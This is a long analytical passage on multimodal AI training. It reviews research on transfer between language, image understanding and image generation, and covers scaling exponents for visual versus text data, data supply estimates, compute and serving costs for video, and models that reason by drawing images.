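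*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, a paper by researchers at Meta and Oxford, aims to map how training on each of three abilities affects the other two: language, image understanding (producing text from an image) and image generation (producing an image from text). In each experiment, the researchers fixed the data for one ability at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens for another.

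| Added training | Effect on language | Effect on image understanding | Effect on image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | – | Clear gain | Clear gain |
| Image understanding | Slight loss | – | Clear gain |
| Image generation | No clear effect | No clear effect | – |

Adding text to the training data raised scores on every group of visual questions, with the largest gains on those that require knowledge or reading text and charts. Training on image understanding made the model slightly worse at text, which these researchers also attribute to the captions. The pattern was the same with raw pixels and with other ways of turning images into tokens, so it doesn't depend on a particular encoder.

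Unlike the 100-billion-token comparison, these experiments don't separate the effect of the added data from the effect of longer training. A network with 200 billion extra tokens trained on five times as much data as one with none, so the parts that text and images share also got five times as much training. The longer training alone could explain some of the improvement. Still, adding image generation also lengthened training, and it improved neither of the other abilities.

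Evidence from inside the network supports the transfer from understanding images to generating them. Tong and colleagues compared which experts in one of their mixture-of-experts models processed image tokens when the model described pictures and when it generated them. The two patterns of expert use had a correlation of at least 0.90 in every layer, although the design did not require the tasks to share experts.

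The Meta and Oxford researchers used this asymmetry to train on less image-generation data. In their 13.5-billion-parameter models, they cut it from 25 to 5 percent of the training data and raised text from 50 to 70 percent. The GenEval score for image generation rose slightly, from 0.467 to 0.482, and accuracy on text tests rose from 52.9 to 54.3 percent. The larger share of text is a simple explanation for the gain on text tests.

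### Concepts withheld from one task

Web data makes it hard to tell whether a model transferred a concept from one kind of training to another or learned it separately in each. To distinguish the two, the same researchers built a small dataset of computer-rendered scenes, each containing one to seven simple objects. They knew every object's colour, shape, size and position, so they could remove a concept from one kind of training and leave it in another. For example, a model might be trained to read captions and answer questions about yellow objects, but never to generate images of them.

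Such a model drew yellow objects no better than one that had never been trained on the colour, and the same was true of shapes. The knowledge didn't immediately transfer in the opposite direction either, even though one network had both skills. A model that had drawn a shape many times couldn't answer questions about it.

Results differed for spatial relations, sizes and numbers of objects. A model that had learned "behind and to the left" only through captions and questions drew that arrangement better than a model with no such training. Learning relations and sizes through drawing didn't help a model answer questions about them, and learning to count through drawing helped only slightly.

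Learning to draw a colour or shape did, however, help models learn to answer questions about it later. The researchers took models that had been trained to draw a concept but not to answer questions about it, and gave them a short period of further training that included such questions. Their average accuracy during this training was 13 to 27 percentage points higher than that of models new to the concept, because they learned much faster. Earlier training on questions did not speed up learning to draw colours, and sped up learning to draw shapes only slightly.

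This is the clearest demonstration of how specific transfer can be. However, it comes from a toy world with only 100 test items per concept, so small differences could be chance. It also suggests that testing merged systems straight after pretraining may overlook knowledge that a little further training would make usable.

### Which parts of the network to share

Competition between modalities depends partly on the network's design. Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward network, which processes every token separately. The Meta and Oxford researchers tested which parts text and images should share. They used simple data for one modality to make the effects easier to detect. To measure the effect on text, for instance, they trained networks on 50 billion tokens of real web text together with images of a single solid colour.

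| What text and images share | Change in text perplexity compared with text-only training |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.272 worse |
| Attention and the final normalisation, which rescales the network's vectors | 0.211 better |
| Only the final normalisation | 0.045 better |
| Nothing | Practically none |

Sharing everything worked worst, and sharing attention while keeping separate feed-forward networks worked best. This design uses no extra compute per token, since each token still passes through only one feed-forward network. It also works on real data. When Tong and colleagues made the same change in one of their models, perplexity fell from 15.93 to 15.13, which by the calculation above is about the improvement expected from 1.5 times the compute. Separating parts of a merged network can therefore help more than merging helped any of Tong and colleagues' models on text.

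Solid-colour images improved text prediction, but the improvement can't come from anything the model learned from them, because a plain blue square contains no information about English. Pictures of random noise helped almost as much, improving text perplexity by 0.183. Real photographs made it 0.075 worse, and video made it 0.052 worse. At a perplexity of about 16, each of these changes is equivalent to no more than a 10 to 15 percent change in compute.

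Language showed the same pattern. When the researchers paired photographs with artificial text in which every word was one letter repeated a few times, image generation improved more than it did with real web text. Some of what looks like transfer must therefore be an effect on the training process, perhaps because an easy second task stabilizes the parts of the model that both modalities use. The claim that learning one modality improves another requires content from one to be useful in the other, but in these experiments the modality with the least content helped most.

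### Spatial reasoning from text

The evidence so far concerns average text prediction, which could hide a gain in one kind of reasoning. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, looked for such a gain inside the networks. They gave text-only problems to ten models from six families, all trained on images as well as text. Some problems were spatial, such as deciding whether a list of steps and turns leads back to the start. Others were purely logical, such as working out whether "not (true and false)" is true.

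Inside each network, the team averaged the vectors for text and the vectors for images, and took the direction from one average to the other. If v is a vector of length 1 in this direction, they replaced the vector h of each token by

h − (h · v)v,

which removes whatever part of h lies along v and leaves the rest alone. In some models, they removed only a fraction of it. If the model uses this direction for spatial problems, it should now do worse on those and about as well as before on the others.

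Chameleon-7B is a Meta model that represents text and images with one shared vocabulary of tokens. When the team removed the direction from it, its score fell by 27.6 percentage points on the navigation problems and rose by 5.6 points on the logical ones. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. The team also removed the original direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model of matching design, and its navigation score fell by only 2 points. So training on images had apparently led Chameleon to handle these written problems in a way that LLaMA didn't.

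In other models too, the intervention hurt performance on spatial problems more than on logical ones, by about 22 points in Liquid, 21 in Emu3, 17 in BAGEL and 8 in Janus-Pro. But in BAGEL it also lowered performance on a set of school mathematics problems by 54 points, which is hard to explain as a spatial effect. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it hurt performance on some problems it was supposed to leave unaffected. For the larger Chameleon-30B, the usual method of finding the direction failed, so the team used another. The team also chose the layers separately for each model, and in some cases the strength of the intervention. This makes it easier to find an effect by searching, though the chosen strengths also worked on problems the team had set aside.

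Zhang and colleagues show that merged models rely on something that training on images introduced or strengthened, but not that the models reason better because of it. A text-only model may solve the same navigation problems equally well in another way. To show a gain, researchers have to compare the scores of the two kinds of model. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with vision did better on spatial problems posed in text than the language models they were built on, so a gain is plausible.

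Qwen2.5-7B, which according to its developers was trained only on text, already used a direction similar to Chameleon's. When the team removed it, the model's performance fell 18.5 points more on spatial problems than on logical ones. Training on text alone had therefore given Qwen2.5-7B much of what training on images gave Chameleon, and training on images strengthened it.

The effect was also narrow in some of the models, where removing the direction left general knowledge and mathematics nearly unchanged. BAGEL, however, got worse at mathematics. The narrow cases fit the research on blindness, in which a lack of sight affected some spatial judgements but not reasoning in general. If vision improves the reasoning of language models, it most likely does so in problems about positions, routes and rotations, which matter for repairing a washing machine but very little for work on a contract.

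### Visual gains from text-only training

Training on text alone can improve a model's visual reasoning. In *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained nine language models on 260,000 text problems, mostly in Korean, with long solutions whose reasoning is mainly in English but keeps key terms in Korean. One of the models, Gemma-3-12B, could already take images as input, and after the training it did better on two Korean tests that use pictures. The gains were large on questions that required reasoning and small on those that only asked for a fact. Researchers had seen this effect before and called it a "multi-modal free lunch".

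Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, used 926 geometry problems to separate such gains into perception, reasoning, and the ability to combine them. For each problem, they made a diagram, a text description with the same information, and a set of simple questions about what the diagram shows. A model that fails the simple questions has trouble with perception, and one that fails the text version has trouble with reasoning. A model that passes both but fails the original problem has trouble combining perception and reasoning.

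Further training on written reasoning mainly helped models with the text versions. It also seemed to improve perception indirectly, because models that had learned to check their own work corrected some of what they had misread. Reinforcement learning with diagrams then improved perception more, especially in models that had first become good at reasoning in text. Failures to combine perception and reasoning decreased least, so they made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

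The models in this study were single systems that received the diagram directly, yet they still failed to use what they had correctly perceived. According to Premise 2, such failures come from separate systems exchanging captions, but they can occur without captions.

The free lunch supports the release version of the argument, since the model already had the visual ability and better reasoning made more of it usable. It fits the learning version less well, because the reasoning came from text and developers raised visual scores without any new visual data.

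### Why transfer is lopsided

Part of the explanation is that visual tests contain a lot of language. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws*, divide the information that two inputs give about an answer into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

R is information that either input gives by itself, U₁ and U₂ are available from only one of them, and S, the synergy, appears only when both are present. For VQA-v2, a large and widely used collection of questions about photographs, they estimated these parts in nats, the unit that results from natural logarithms:

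| Source of information about the answer | Nats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 1.614 | 67% |
| Either the question or the picture | 0.531 | 22% |
| Only the picture | 0.127 | 5% |
| The two in combination | 0.144 | 6% |

In tests that ask about images, two thirds of the information about the answer is in the wording of the question. If someone asks what colour a banana is, "yellow" is a good guess without looking. A model that knows more about language and the world will therefore score better on such a test even if its vision hasn't improved. Text-only tests have no comparable share of questions that a model could answer from pictures.

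This can't be the whole explanation, because language also helped the Meta and Oxford networks generate images without any prompt, when there was no wording to exploit. The experiment with repeated letters suggests that at least some of that help doesn't depend on what the text is about.

Ma and Narayanan's experiments suggest another reason. They criticise earlier scaling laws, including Aghajanyan and colleagues', for counting how much data each modality has but ignoring how much of it comes in matching pairs. To test whether pairing matters, they trained small networks on pictures of four handwritten digits and recordings of four spoken digits. Each network had to name a digit found only in the picture, a digit found only in the recording, a digit found in both, and the last digit of a sum that required a number from each.

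Unpaired pictures and recordings helped with the first three tasks but never with the sum. The network stayed at chance on the sum until it had trained on at least 2,900 different pairs, with about 40,000 exposures counting repeats. When all the pairs came at the beginning of training, the network learned the sum and then forgot it. When they all came at the end, it made only a quarter as much progress as when they were spread throughout.

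These results support half of the third premise. Networks can learn something from pairs that they can't learn from separate data, and this ability can appear quite suddenly once there are enough pairs. But when the researchers tested the networks on a picture or a recording alone, those trained on more pairs were no better at reading the digits that only one input gave. Pairing helped only in the task that needed both inputs. The networks had only about half a million parameters and were naming digits, so the results are weak evidence about reasoning. Still, they illustrate how the mutual information between modalities can be useful without making a model better at text.

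The blog post *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* attributes the missing transfer to the data instead. Text is abstract and comes in separate symbols, while images are continuous and full of detail, and captions connect the two only loosely. The post's description of a photograph of a boat between two mountainsides takes more than 90 words but omits the shape of the ripples and the exact greens of the trees. Video and sound match far better. When a door slams, the picture and the noise arrive together without anyone having to label them. The author expects the most powerful multimodal systems of the next five to ten years to learn from video and sound, and to use text mainly as a convenient interface for people.

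Language helps vision a great deal, so the claim that cross-modal transfer "has not been observed at all" is too strong. The claim has held up better for transfer from vision to text. If the post is right, merging video with sound could still produce large gains, but they would not extend to the abstract reasoning that people do in words, so the forecast's fourth premise would be false.

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that models trained on different kinds of data become more alike as they improve, even when trained separately, because they are all modelling the same world. Image and language models, for instance, increasingly represent the same things as similar. The Meta and Oxford researchers suggest this is one reason language helps vision, since a network that has learned the structure of the world from text needs less visual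 data to learn the rest.

The hypothesis is encouraging for merging because similar representations are easier to join, but it also implies a limit on the gains. If a language model approaches the same picture of the world from text alone, it has less and less to learn from images. Qwen2.5-7B, which learned its spatial direction from text, appears to be an example. If the hypothesis holds, weak language models would gain the most from vision and the leading ones the least.

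The two views lead to different predictions. If loose captions are the obstacle, models should start to improve at text when the words they train on follow the pictures more closely, as when someone explains a repair while filming it. If the representations converge anyway, better captions won't change much, and the benefit to text should shrink as language models grow. An experiment that varied both how closely the narration follows the pictures and the size of the model could distinguish between the two views.

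## The processing power and data that merging requires

Most of the experiments on transfer used small networks and short inputs, so more processing power might produce benefits that didn't appear in them. The sixth premise is that processing power is the main thing missing. Whether this is true depends on how much processing power merging requires, how soon that amount becomes affordable, and whether something else runs short first.

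### An hour of video in tokens

Suppose the washing-machine repair takes an hour and the assistant receives one camera frame a second. At 256 tokens a frame, the video comes to

3,600 × 256 = 921,600 tokens.

An hour of continuous speech contains about 9,000 words, or roughly 12,000 tokens of transcript, so an hour of video takes about 77 times as many tokens. Sound falls in between. Epoch AI estimated in a 2024 report on the limits of scaling that well-compressed audio is just under 100 text-equivalent tokens a second, or at most 360,000 an hour.

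Sampling one frame a second also leaves out much of the motion that a model is supposed to learn from video. During a fast spin, the drum turns about 20 times a second, so the camera would miss the wobble entirely. At 30 frames a second, the hour of video would take 27.6 million tokens.

The work per token has two parts. A network with N active parameters, l layers and vectors of width d needs about

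2N + 4·l·d·m

operations to process a token that comes after m others. The first part is the same for every token, while the second is the cost of attention, which grows as the input gets longer. One of the networks that Tong and colleagues trained has 1.5 billion active parameters, 16 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Its first part is 3 billion operations, and attention adds about 131,000 for each earlier token. The two parts are equal after about 22,900 tokens, or 90 seconds of video. By the end of the hour, attention would take 40 times as much work as everything else. Wider networks reach the crossover later, but they reach it.

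Tong and colleagues limited the processing power they needed by training on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which hold only 16 seconds of video. Their experiments therefore can't show what a network might learn from video of a whole repair.

Developers can reduce the computation that attention requires in several ways. With a sliding window, each token attends only to the most recent tokens. Sparse attention selects some of the earlier tokens, from any position. Linear attention replaces the comparisons between individual tokens with a running summary of fixed size. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use three layers of linear attention for every layer of full attention, which cuts the quadratic part of the computation to a quarter.

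The difference is visible in commercial models. In September 2026, Epoch AI measured how long models took to produce their first word after receiving text prompts of up to about 900,000 tokens. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the fitted time in seconds was

0.59 + 11.57x + 10.42x²,

where x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. That gives about 20 seconds for a prompt as long as the hour of video and 0.7 seconds for one as long as the transcript. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no measurable quadratic part and would take about 12 seconds for the longer prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra would also take about 12 or 13 seconds, so the shape of the curve matters little at this length. It matters much more at 10 million tokens, or about 11 hours of video. If the fitted curves hold that far, Terra would need 14 minutes and Sonnet 5 a little over two.

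The other remedy is to use fewer tokens per frame. Epoch AI's 2024 report contrasts Chameleon, which used 1,024 tokens for an image, with an encoding that needed only 32. Cutting each frame from 256 tokens to 32 would reduce the hour of video to 115,200 tokens and lower the number of comparisons by a factor of 64.

Compression this strong can bring back the problem that merging was supposed to solve. Epoch AI counts those 32 image tokens as equal to 22 text tokens because they come from a smaller vocabulary. At 15.6 bits each, 22 text tokens can carry about 340 bits, less than half as much as a 50-token caption. A learned code can use its bits more efficiently than English does, but it still has to discard nearly everything in the picture before anyone asks about it.

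### How much data pictures need

Training raises a different question: how should a developer divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more data? Tong and colleagues answered it separately for text and images, with a method that researchers call IsoFLOP analysis:

1. Choose a compute budget, C.
2. Train networks of several sizes, giving each as many tokens as the budget allows. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, a network twice as large gets half as many.
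3. Plot the loss against the logarithm of network size. Small networks lack capacity and large ones lack data, so the points form a U.
4. Fit a parabola to the points and take its lowest point as the best size for that budget.
5. Repeat with other budgets, then fit a line through the best sizes on logarithmic scales.

The slope of that line is the exponent a in N ∝ C^a. The best amount of data follows D ∝ C^b, and a and b add up to 1 because N times D must be proportional to C.

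For language, the team found that the ideal number of parameters grows as compute to the power of 0.47 and the ideal amount of data as compute to the power of 0.53, so the two should grow at nearly the same rate. For vision, the exponents were 0.37 and 0.63. With a hundred times the compute, the ideal amount of text grows 11.5-fold (100^0.53) and the ideal amount of visual data 18-fold (100^0.63).

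A merged network has only one size at a time, which makes the mismatch worse. To find how much data each modality needs at a given size, we can eliminate C from the two formulas:

D ∝ N^(b/a).

The exponent b/a is 0.53/0.47 ≈ 1.13 for language and 0.63/0.37 ≈ 1.70 for vision, so the ratio of visual data to text grows as N^0.57, where N is the number of parameters. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies that ratio by 100^0.57 ≈ 14, and going from 1 billion to 1 trillion multiplies it by 1,000^0.57 ≈ 51.

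These figures describe how the ratio changes, not how much data a network needs. To calculate amounts, we can assume that a network of 1 billion parameters needs 20 billion text tokens and 20 billion image tokens. The text figure is a common rule of thumb, but the image figure is an invented starting point.

| Parameters | Text tokens | Visual tokens | Visual tokens per text token |
|---|---|---|---|
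| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 billion | 1 |
| 100 billion | 3.6 trillion | 50 trillion | 14 |
| 1 trillion | 49 trillion | 2,500 trillion | 51 |

Training the largest of these networks on its visual data alone would take 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 30 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, one of the largest known training runs. A developer with less compute would have to either train the network on too little visual data or use a smaller network and train it on far more text than is efficient.

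A mixture of experts narrows the gap. In a model with 16 times as many experts as it used for each token, the exponents were 0.41 and 0.59 for language and 0.36 and 0.64 for vision. By the same arithmetic, the ratio grows about 5-fold by 100 billion active parameters and 10-fold by a trillion.

The gap between vision and language narrowed because the data exponent for language rose much more than the one for vision, which went from 0.63 to 0.64. This is probably because text benefits especially from a large number of parameters. When experts supply those parameters, the active part of the network can stay smaller and the compute can go into more tokens. In one of the team's models, many more experts ended up dedicated to text than to images, even though the training encouraged the router to use them all evenly. Because the design narrows the gap by requiring more text, it only partly helps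 a developer who is short of text.

Experts also take up memory. The team's largest version had 51.5 billion parameters but used only about 1.5 billion for each token. Storing all the parameters at 16 bits each takes 103 gigabytes, compared with 3 gigabytes for a dense network that does the same amount of work per token. The tokens also spread unevenly across the experts, which leaves some chips idle while others finish.

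### From 10²¹ FLOP to the largest models

Tong and colleagues' comparisons go up to 10²¹ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 500,000 times as much, so the figure of 51 is a long extrapolation, and it is very sensitive to the exponents. The ratio would grow 20-fold by a trillion parameters if the vision exponent a were 0.39 instead of 0.37, and about 150-fold if it were 0.35.

Researchers have misestimated exponents of this kind before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best size of a language model grows with training compute, C, as C^0.73, which implied that developers should put most new compute into larger networks. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.5, which meant that models such as GPT-3 had been much too large for their training data.

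The measurements also track the loss from generating images, and a network that only has to understand images may need less data. The token counts leave out the large collection of captioned pictures that the frozen image encoder had already learned from. The finding that vision needs more data seems more reliable than the estimate of how much more, because it held in both the dense networks and the mixtures of experts.

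### A reserve for when text runs short

A lot of visual data exists, which helps if vision needs this much. Epoch AI has estimated the amounts more than once. The table compares the estimates in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), which Epoch's researchers later revised, with those implied by the 2024 report's rate of 22 tokens per image or second of video.

| Public data | Raw amount | Text-equivalent tokens in the paper | Text-equivalent tokens in the 2024 report |
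|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the indexed web | – | 510 trillion | about 500 trillion |
| Images | about 10 trillion | 300 trillion | about 220 trillion |
| Video | about 10 trillion seconds | 1,350 trillion | about 220 trillion |
| Audio | 0.5–1 trillion seconds | – | 50–100 trillion |

The two figures for video differ sixfold, and the choice of encoding can change them by much more. The same videos come to 2,560 trillion tokens at 256 tokens per second, and to more than 10,000 trillion at 1,024. Tokens are a poor unit for comparing a film with a book, because encoding the same film differently can quadruple its token count.

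The 2024 report's overall range, from 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens, depends on similar choices. In Epoch AI's illustration of the high end, each image or second of video counts as 100 tokens, the stock doubles by 2030, and filters remove 80 percent of it. Models then train on the remainder ten times, which multiplies the effective total by ten.

The newest of these estimates, in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (September 2025), puts the supply of public human-written text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. According to the report, the largest training runs could plausibly exhaust that supply before 2027. Images, sound and video might increase the public stock of data tenfold or more.

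This supports a version of the forecast that doesn't depend on images providing any special information. If parameters and data grow in proportion, usable compute grows with the square of the data. Ten times the data would allow a training run with a hundred times the compute, about the increase from one early GPT model to the next.

The weak point is the assumption that a visual token is worth as much as a text token. Let w be its value relative to text. If text makes up one part of the stock and other modalities nine, the useful data grows by a factor of 1 + 9w, and the training run it can support grows by

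(1 + 9w)².

This is 100 when w = 1, 3.6 when w = 0.1, and 1.2 when w = 0.01. Epoch AI says its tenfold figure likewise holds only if training on the data improves valuable abilities by a matching amount.

The value of w depends on the task. For predicting text it seems to be close to zero, since half a trillion tokens of video barely changed the perplexity of Tong and colleagues' models. For answering questions about pictures it can be higher than 1, since a mixture of other data worked better than more questions of the same kind. Video adds little to text prediction partly because it is repetitive. In an hour of film from a fixed camera, most frames are nearly identical to the previous one, and the text already contains much of what they show, such as the fact that water runs downhill.

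Transcribing the speech in videos takes less processing power than training on the videos themselves, but it yields little text. Even if all 10 trillion seconds contained speech, the transcripts would come to about 33 trillion tokens, or 6 or 7 percent of the indexed web. By comparison, *AI in 2030* reports that OpenAI's models were generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, a rate of more than 36 trillion a year.

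Text that models write is the main alternative to video as a source of data. It works best where a program can check the result, as in mathematics and coding. Epoch AI's 2024 report estimates, speculatively, that generating good enough data would take about as much compute as training on it, which would double the compute needed for a run. A developer who mainly wants better reasoning may well prefer generated text to a large amount of video with a small w.

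It is also unclear how soon text will run short. The original version of *Will we run out of data?* projected that models would use up high-quality text by 2024, and Epoch AI later moved that date to 2028. OpenAI's pretraining losses have fallen faster since early 2026 than before, so no shortage has yet held the company back.

### What else the chips could do

With a fixed compute budget, training a network on video leaves less compute for training it on text. The developer could instead use the compute that goes to video to train a larger text model, run more reinforcement learning, or answer more customers' requests.

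Reinforcement learning is a strong competitor for compute, because OpenAI used it to get from GPT-4o to o1 without changing modalities. According to *AI in 2030*, developers may soon use as much compute for post-training as for pretraining. Running models for customers already takes the largest share of compute, at 60 to 80 percent.

Developers' past choices suggest that they considered vision a worse investment than language. As of 2024, the image-only model that used the most compute in Epoch AI's database had used 4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a hundredth of what the leading language models used. When developers mixed modalities, images typically made up 10 to 40 percent of the training data. But those choices reflect what customers would pay for at the time, and demand for robots or live assistants could lead developers to choose differently.

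Growth in computing power makes these trade-offs easier over time. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A single company's computing power can grow faster if it takes a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips.

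At a growth rate of g a year, a k-fold increase takes ln k / ln g years.

| Increase in compute | What it could pay for | At 2.5-fold a year | At 4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | As many visual tokens as text tokens | 9 months | 6 months |
| 15-fold | 14 visual tokens for each text token | 3.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 52-fold | 51 visual tokens for each text token | 4.3 years | 2.9 years |
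| 100-fold | The added compute of an early GPT generation | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |

The first row matters most to a cautious developer, because an even mix of text and images requires less additional compute than a year of growth provides. The third row is much less attractive, because a company that waited until it had 52 times its present compute and then used the increase for visual data would give up more than half of a hundredfold step in text, measured on a logarithmic scale. Merging would have to produce a very large gain to justify that.

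### Serving live sound and video

A developer pays once to train a model, but pays to run it every time someone uses it. Epoch AI's September report lists Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5 as $6.25 per million tokens to process and store new input, and $0.50 per million each time the model reuses stored input. If video cost the same per token as text, processing the hour of repair video would cost $5.76. If the user asked one question a minute, and the model used all the input so far to answer each one, reusing the stored input would add about $14. A transcript of the same hour would cost about 26 cents in total.

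An hour of video also nearly fills the million-token limit on a Claude model's input. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accept slightly more, but OpenAI charges double for input once a request passes 272,000 tokens, which is about 18 minutes of video. By default, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, condenses older material before a request reaches that length. A video assistant that condensed older footage into a written summary would again be working from a description of what it had seen.

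A network stores a set of numbers for every token in each layer so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole video whenever a new frame arrives. In Tong and colleagues' network, this takes about 33 kilobytes a token at 16-bit precision, or 30 gigabytes for the hour. The active parameters take up only 3 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one chip could hold the history of only two such repairs, even with this small network.

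Producing live video takes even more processing power. Tong and colleagues' models take 25 steps per frame and run the network twice per step on 256 tokens. That makes 12,800 token computations per frame, or 307,200 a second at 24 frames a second, whereas speech needs only three or four text tokens a second. For a network with 100 billion active parameters, live video would require about 6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Epoch AI assumes an H100 performs 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so video for one viewer would occupy nearly 80 chips.

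Developers can train a generator to use fewer steps, or use a smaller network for generation. Using a smaller network is usually easier, and it moves the design back towards separate parts, as the need for quick responses did with GPT-Live.

The capacity to run AI models is growing quickly, but so is demand. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But in May 2026, Epoch AI expected a shortage of compute soon, especially for work with long inputs. Live video would compete for that same capacity.

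### Which shortage comes first

Processing power and memory are the limit for long or live video. A company can't offer everyone an assistant that watches at 30 frames a second, however well it designs the network. More chips would directly strengthen the release version of the argument.

More computing power would do less for the learning version. At Epoch AI's assumed speed, a single H100 could perform 10²¹ operations in about two weeks. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could in principle match GPT-4's entire training compute in about four hours. These chips are busy and spread over many sites, but a company with that many could test merging at thousands of times the scale of the published experiments. If compute were the only obstacle to a large gain in reasoning, the leading laboratories should have been able to find at least the beginning of that gain.

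Design changes have greatly improved merged models without extra data or training compute. After giving text and images separate feed-forward networks, Tong and colleagues added a better image encoder, a mixture of experts and a different target for image prediction. The encoder and the mixture of experts lowered text perplexity from 15.13 to 12.49, which is equivalent to a little over four times the compute by the conversion used earlier for these models. Text-only models also benefit from a mixture of experts, so most of this gain has little to do with merging. The improvement in images is more relevant to merging. On a test of how well pictures follow detailed prompts, the three additions together raised the score from 0.47 to 0.65, and more than half of the increase came from the encoder.

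More computing power can only partly make up for a shortage of paired data, such as captioned images, which Tong and colleagues found essential for both understanding and generating pictures. Models can produce some of the missing pairs, but their descriptions leave out whatever they fail to detect. Tong's team used one model to write new captions for its images and another to describe the actions in about 12 million video clips and then check its own descriptions.

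Scarce data may be more useful than its volume suggests. When the team trained models on 200 billion tokens to predict what a moving robot's camera would show next, the models became competitive even though robot navigation data made up only 1 percent of the mix. They learned most of the rest of the skill from general video. Navigation is a favourable case because ordinary video often shows the view from a camera moving through rooms and streets. But it doesn't record how hard a hand has to pull to free a stuck hose. Someone has to collect that data with a robot before a model can learn from it, however many chips are available.

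## Abilities that appear only in a combined system

Training on even a small amount of robot data might give a network a new ability if it already handles language and images. Averages such as text perplexity would barely change, so the ability needs its own test. An ability counts here if none of the separate parts has it and the same parts joined by orchestration don't match it at the same cost.

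Let s_M be the success rate of the merged system, s_A and s_B the rates of two separate parts, and s_O the rate of the best orchestrated system that costs as much to build and run. The gain is

G = s_M − max(s_A, s_B, s_O).

Suppose the task is to point at the part of a washing machine that is making a noise. A sound model can't tell where the part is and a vision model can't detect the noise, so each alone might succeed 10 percent of the time by guessing. If the two models work together, the sound model could report that the grinding repeats twice a second, and the vision model could look for a part that turns at that rate. If this works 85 percent of the time and a merged system succeeds 90 percent of the time, the merged system is 80 points better than either model alone but only 5 points better than the two working together. Researchers and companies almost always report the merged system's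 score (s_M) and often report a single model's score (s_A or s_B), but they rarely measure the score of separate models working together (s_O).

### Drawing as a step in reasoning

A model can use a picture as a step in its reasoning, just as it can use a written sentence. The simplest example is a crop. Suppose a system shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 224, then cuts it into patches 14 pixels wide. A dial that was 400 pixels wide now measures about 22, less than two patches, and its needle is no longer visible. A model with image tools can write a command to crop the dial from the original file. A program runs the command and returns the crop at 224 pixels wide, so the dial now spans 16 patches, and the model continues reasoning with the crop's tokens in its input. The model can also write code that adds a line to a geometry diagram or traces a route on a map.

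A unified model can itself generate an image partway through its answer, then continue writing with that image in its input. *DeltaV* (2026) describes a third approach, in which the model keeps compressed visual information in hidden vectors and never produces a visible image. This uses fewer tokens, but people can't inspect the intermediate steps.

With the settings that Tong and colleagues used, generating one picture takes 12,800 token computations. A model that writes 100 tokens of drawing code and then processes the 256 tokens of the result needs 356, so it could make about 36 drawings with the computation used for one generated picture. Generators that need fewer steps would narrow this gap, but a fair test has to allow the tool-using model as many attempts as the same computation allows.

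Image tools do help. In *Visual Sketchpad* (2024), Yushi Hu and colleagues let GPT-4o draw lines, boxes and marks by writing code, which improved its performance by an average of 12.7 percent on mathematics tasks and 8.6 percent on visual ones over the same model without tools. In April 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model that plans for robots. According to devtake's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 is the brain, not the hands*, it read gauges and similar instruments correctly 86 percent of the time alone and 93 percent with "agentic vision", which lets it zoom in and run code on the image. The tools halved its errors, but the previous version had managed 23 percent, so 63 of the 70 points of progress came from the newer model and only 7 from the tools.

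These gains come from orchestration, because a separate program does the cropping or drawing. They raise s_O, which raises the standard that unified models have to beat.

The best case for generating pictures comes from grid games. In *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, Chengzu Li and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model to track a series of moves either in writing or by drawing the board after each move. In FrozenLake, where a player crosses ice full of holes, drawing beat writing by more than 20 percentage points, partly because the written versions got the holes' positions wrong. In two games with simpler boards, writing did about as well. This is good evidence for the second premise, that text loses information that matters. It doesn't show that the network itself has to do the drawing, because the study had no control in which an ordinary game program drew the boards, which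 it could do exactly and with almost no computation.

Elsewhere the results are mixed. *ThinkMorph* (2025) reports that generating images improved image understanding in a unified model trained to alternate between text and images. It also notes that in most earlier work, training on generation made models worse at understanding, and vice versa. *How RL Unlocks the Aha Moment in Geometric Interleaved Reasoning* (2026) found that adding generated diagrams often lowered performance in geometry until the researchers applied reinforcement learning.

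One likely reason is that image generators learn from all kinds of pictures and aim for a good general likeness, a point *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) makes about models that draw for themselves. A slightly crooked window doesn't matter in an illustration of a house, but a slightly misplaced corner in a triangle may lead to a false measurement in the next step of a proof. Pipelines with tools draw the corner where the code puts it, although the same paper finds them sensitive to how the tools are set up and prone to passing errors along.

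Two papers propose different fixes. *Model Guides You How to Draw* (2026) has the model decide when a picture is worth making, since an unhelpful one wastes compute and can mislead later steps. *Bridging Modal Isolation in Interleaved Thinking* (2026) finds a failure where a model switches between text and images, and uses reinforcement learning to train those switches directly. Both fixes imply that combining the two abilities in one network doesn't automatically make them work together. Chung and colleagues found the same with diagrams, which their models could perceive correctly but still fail to use.

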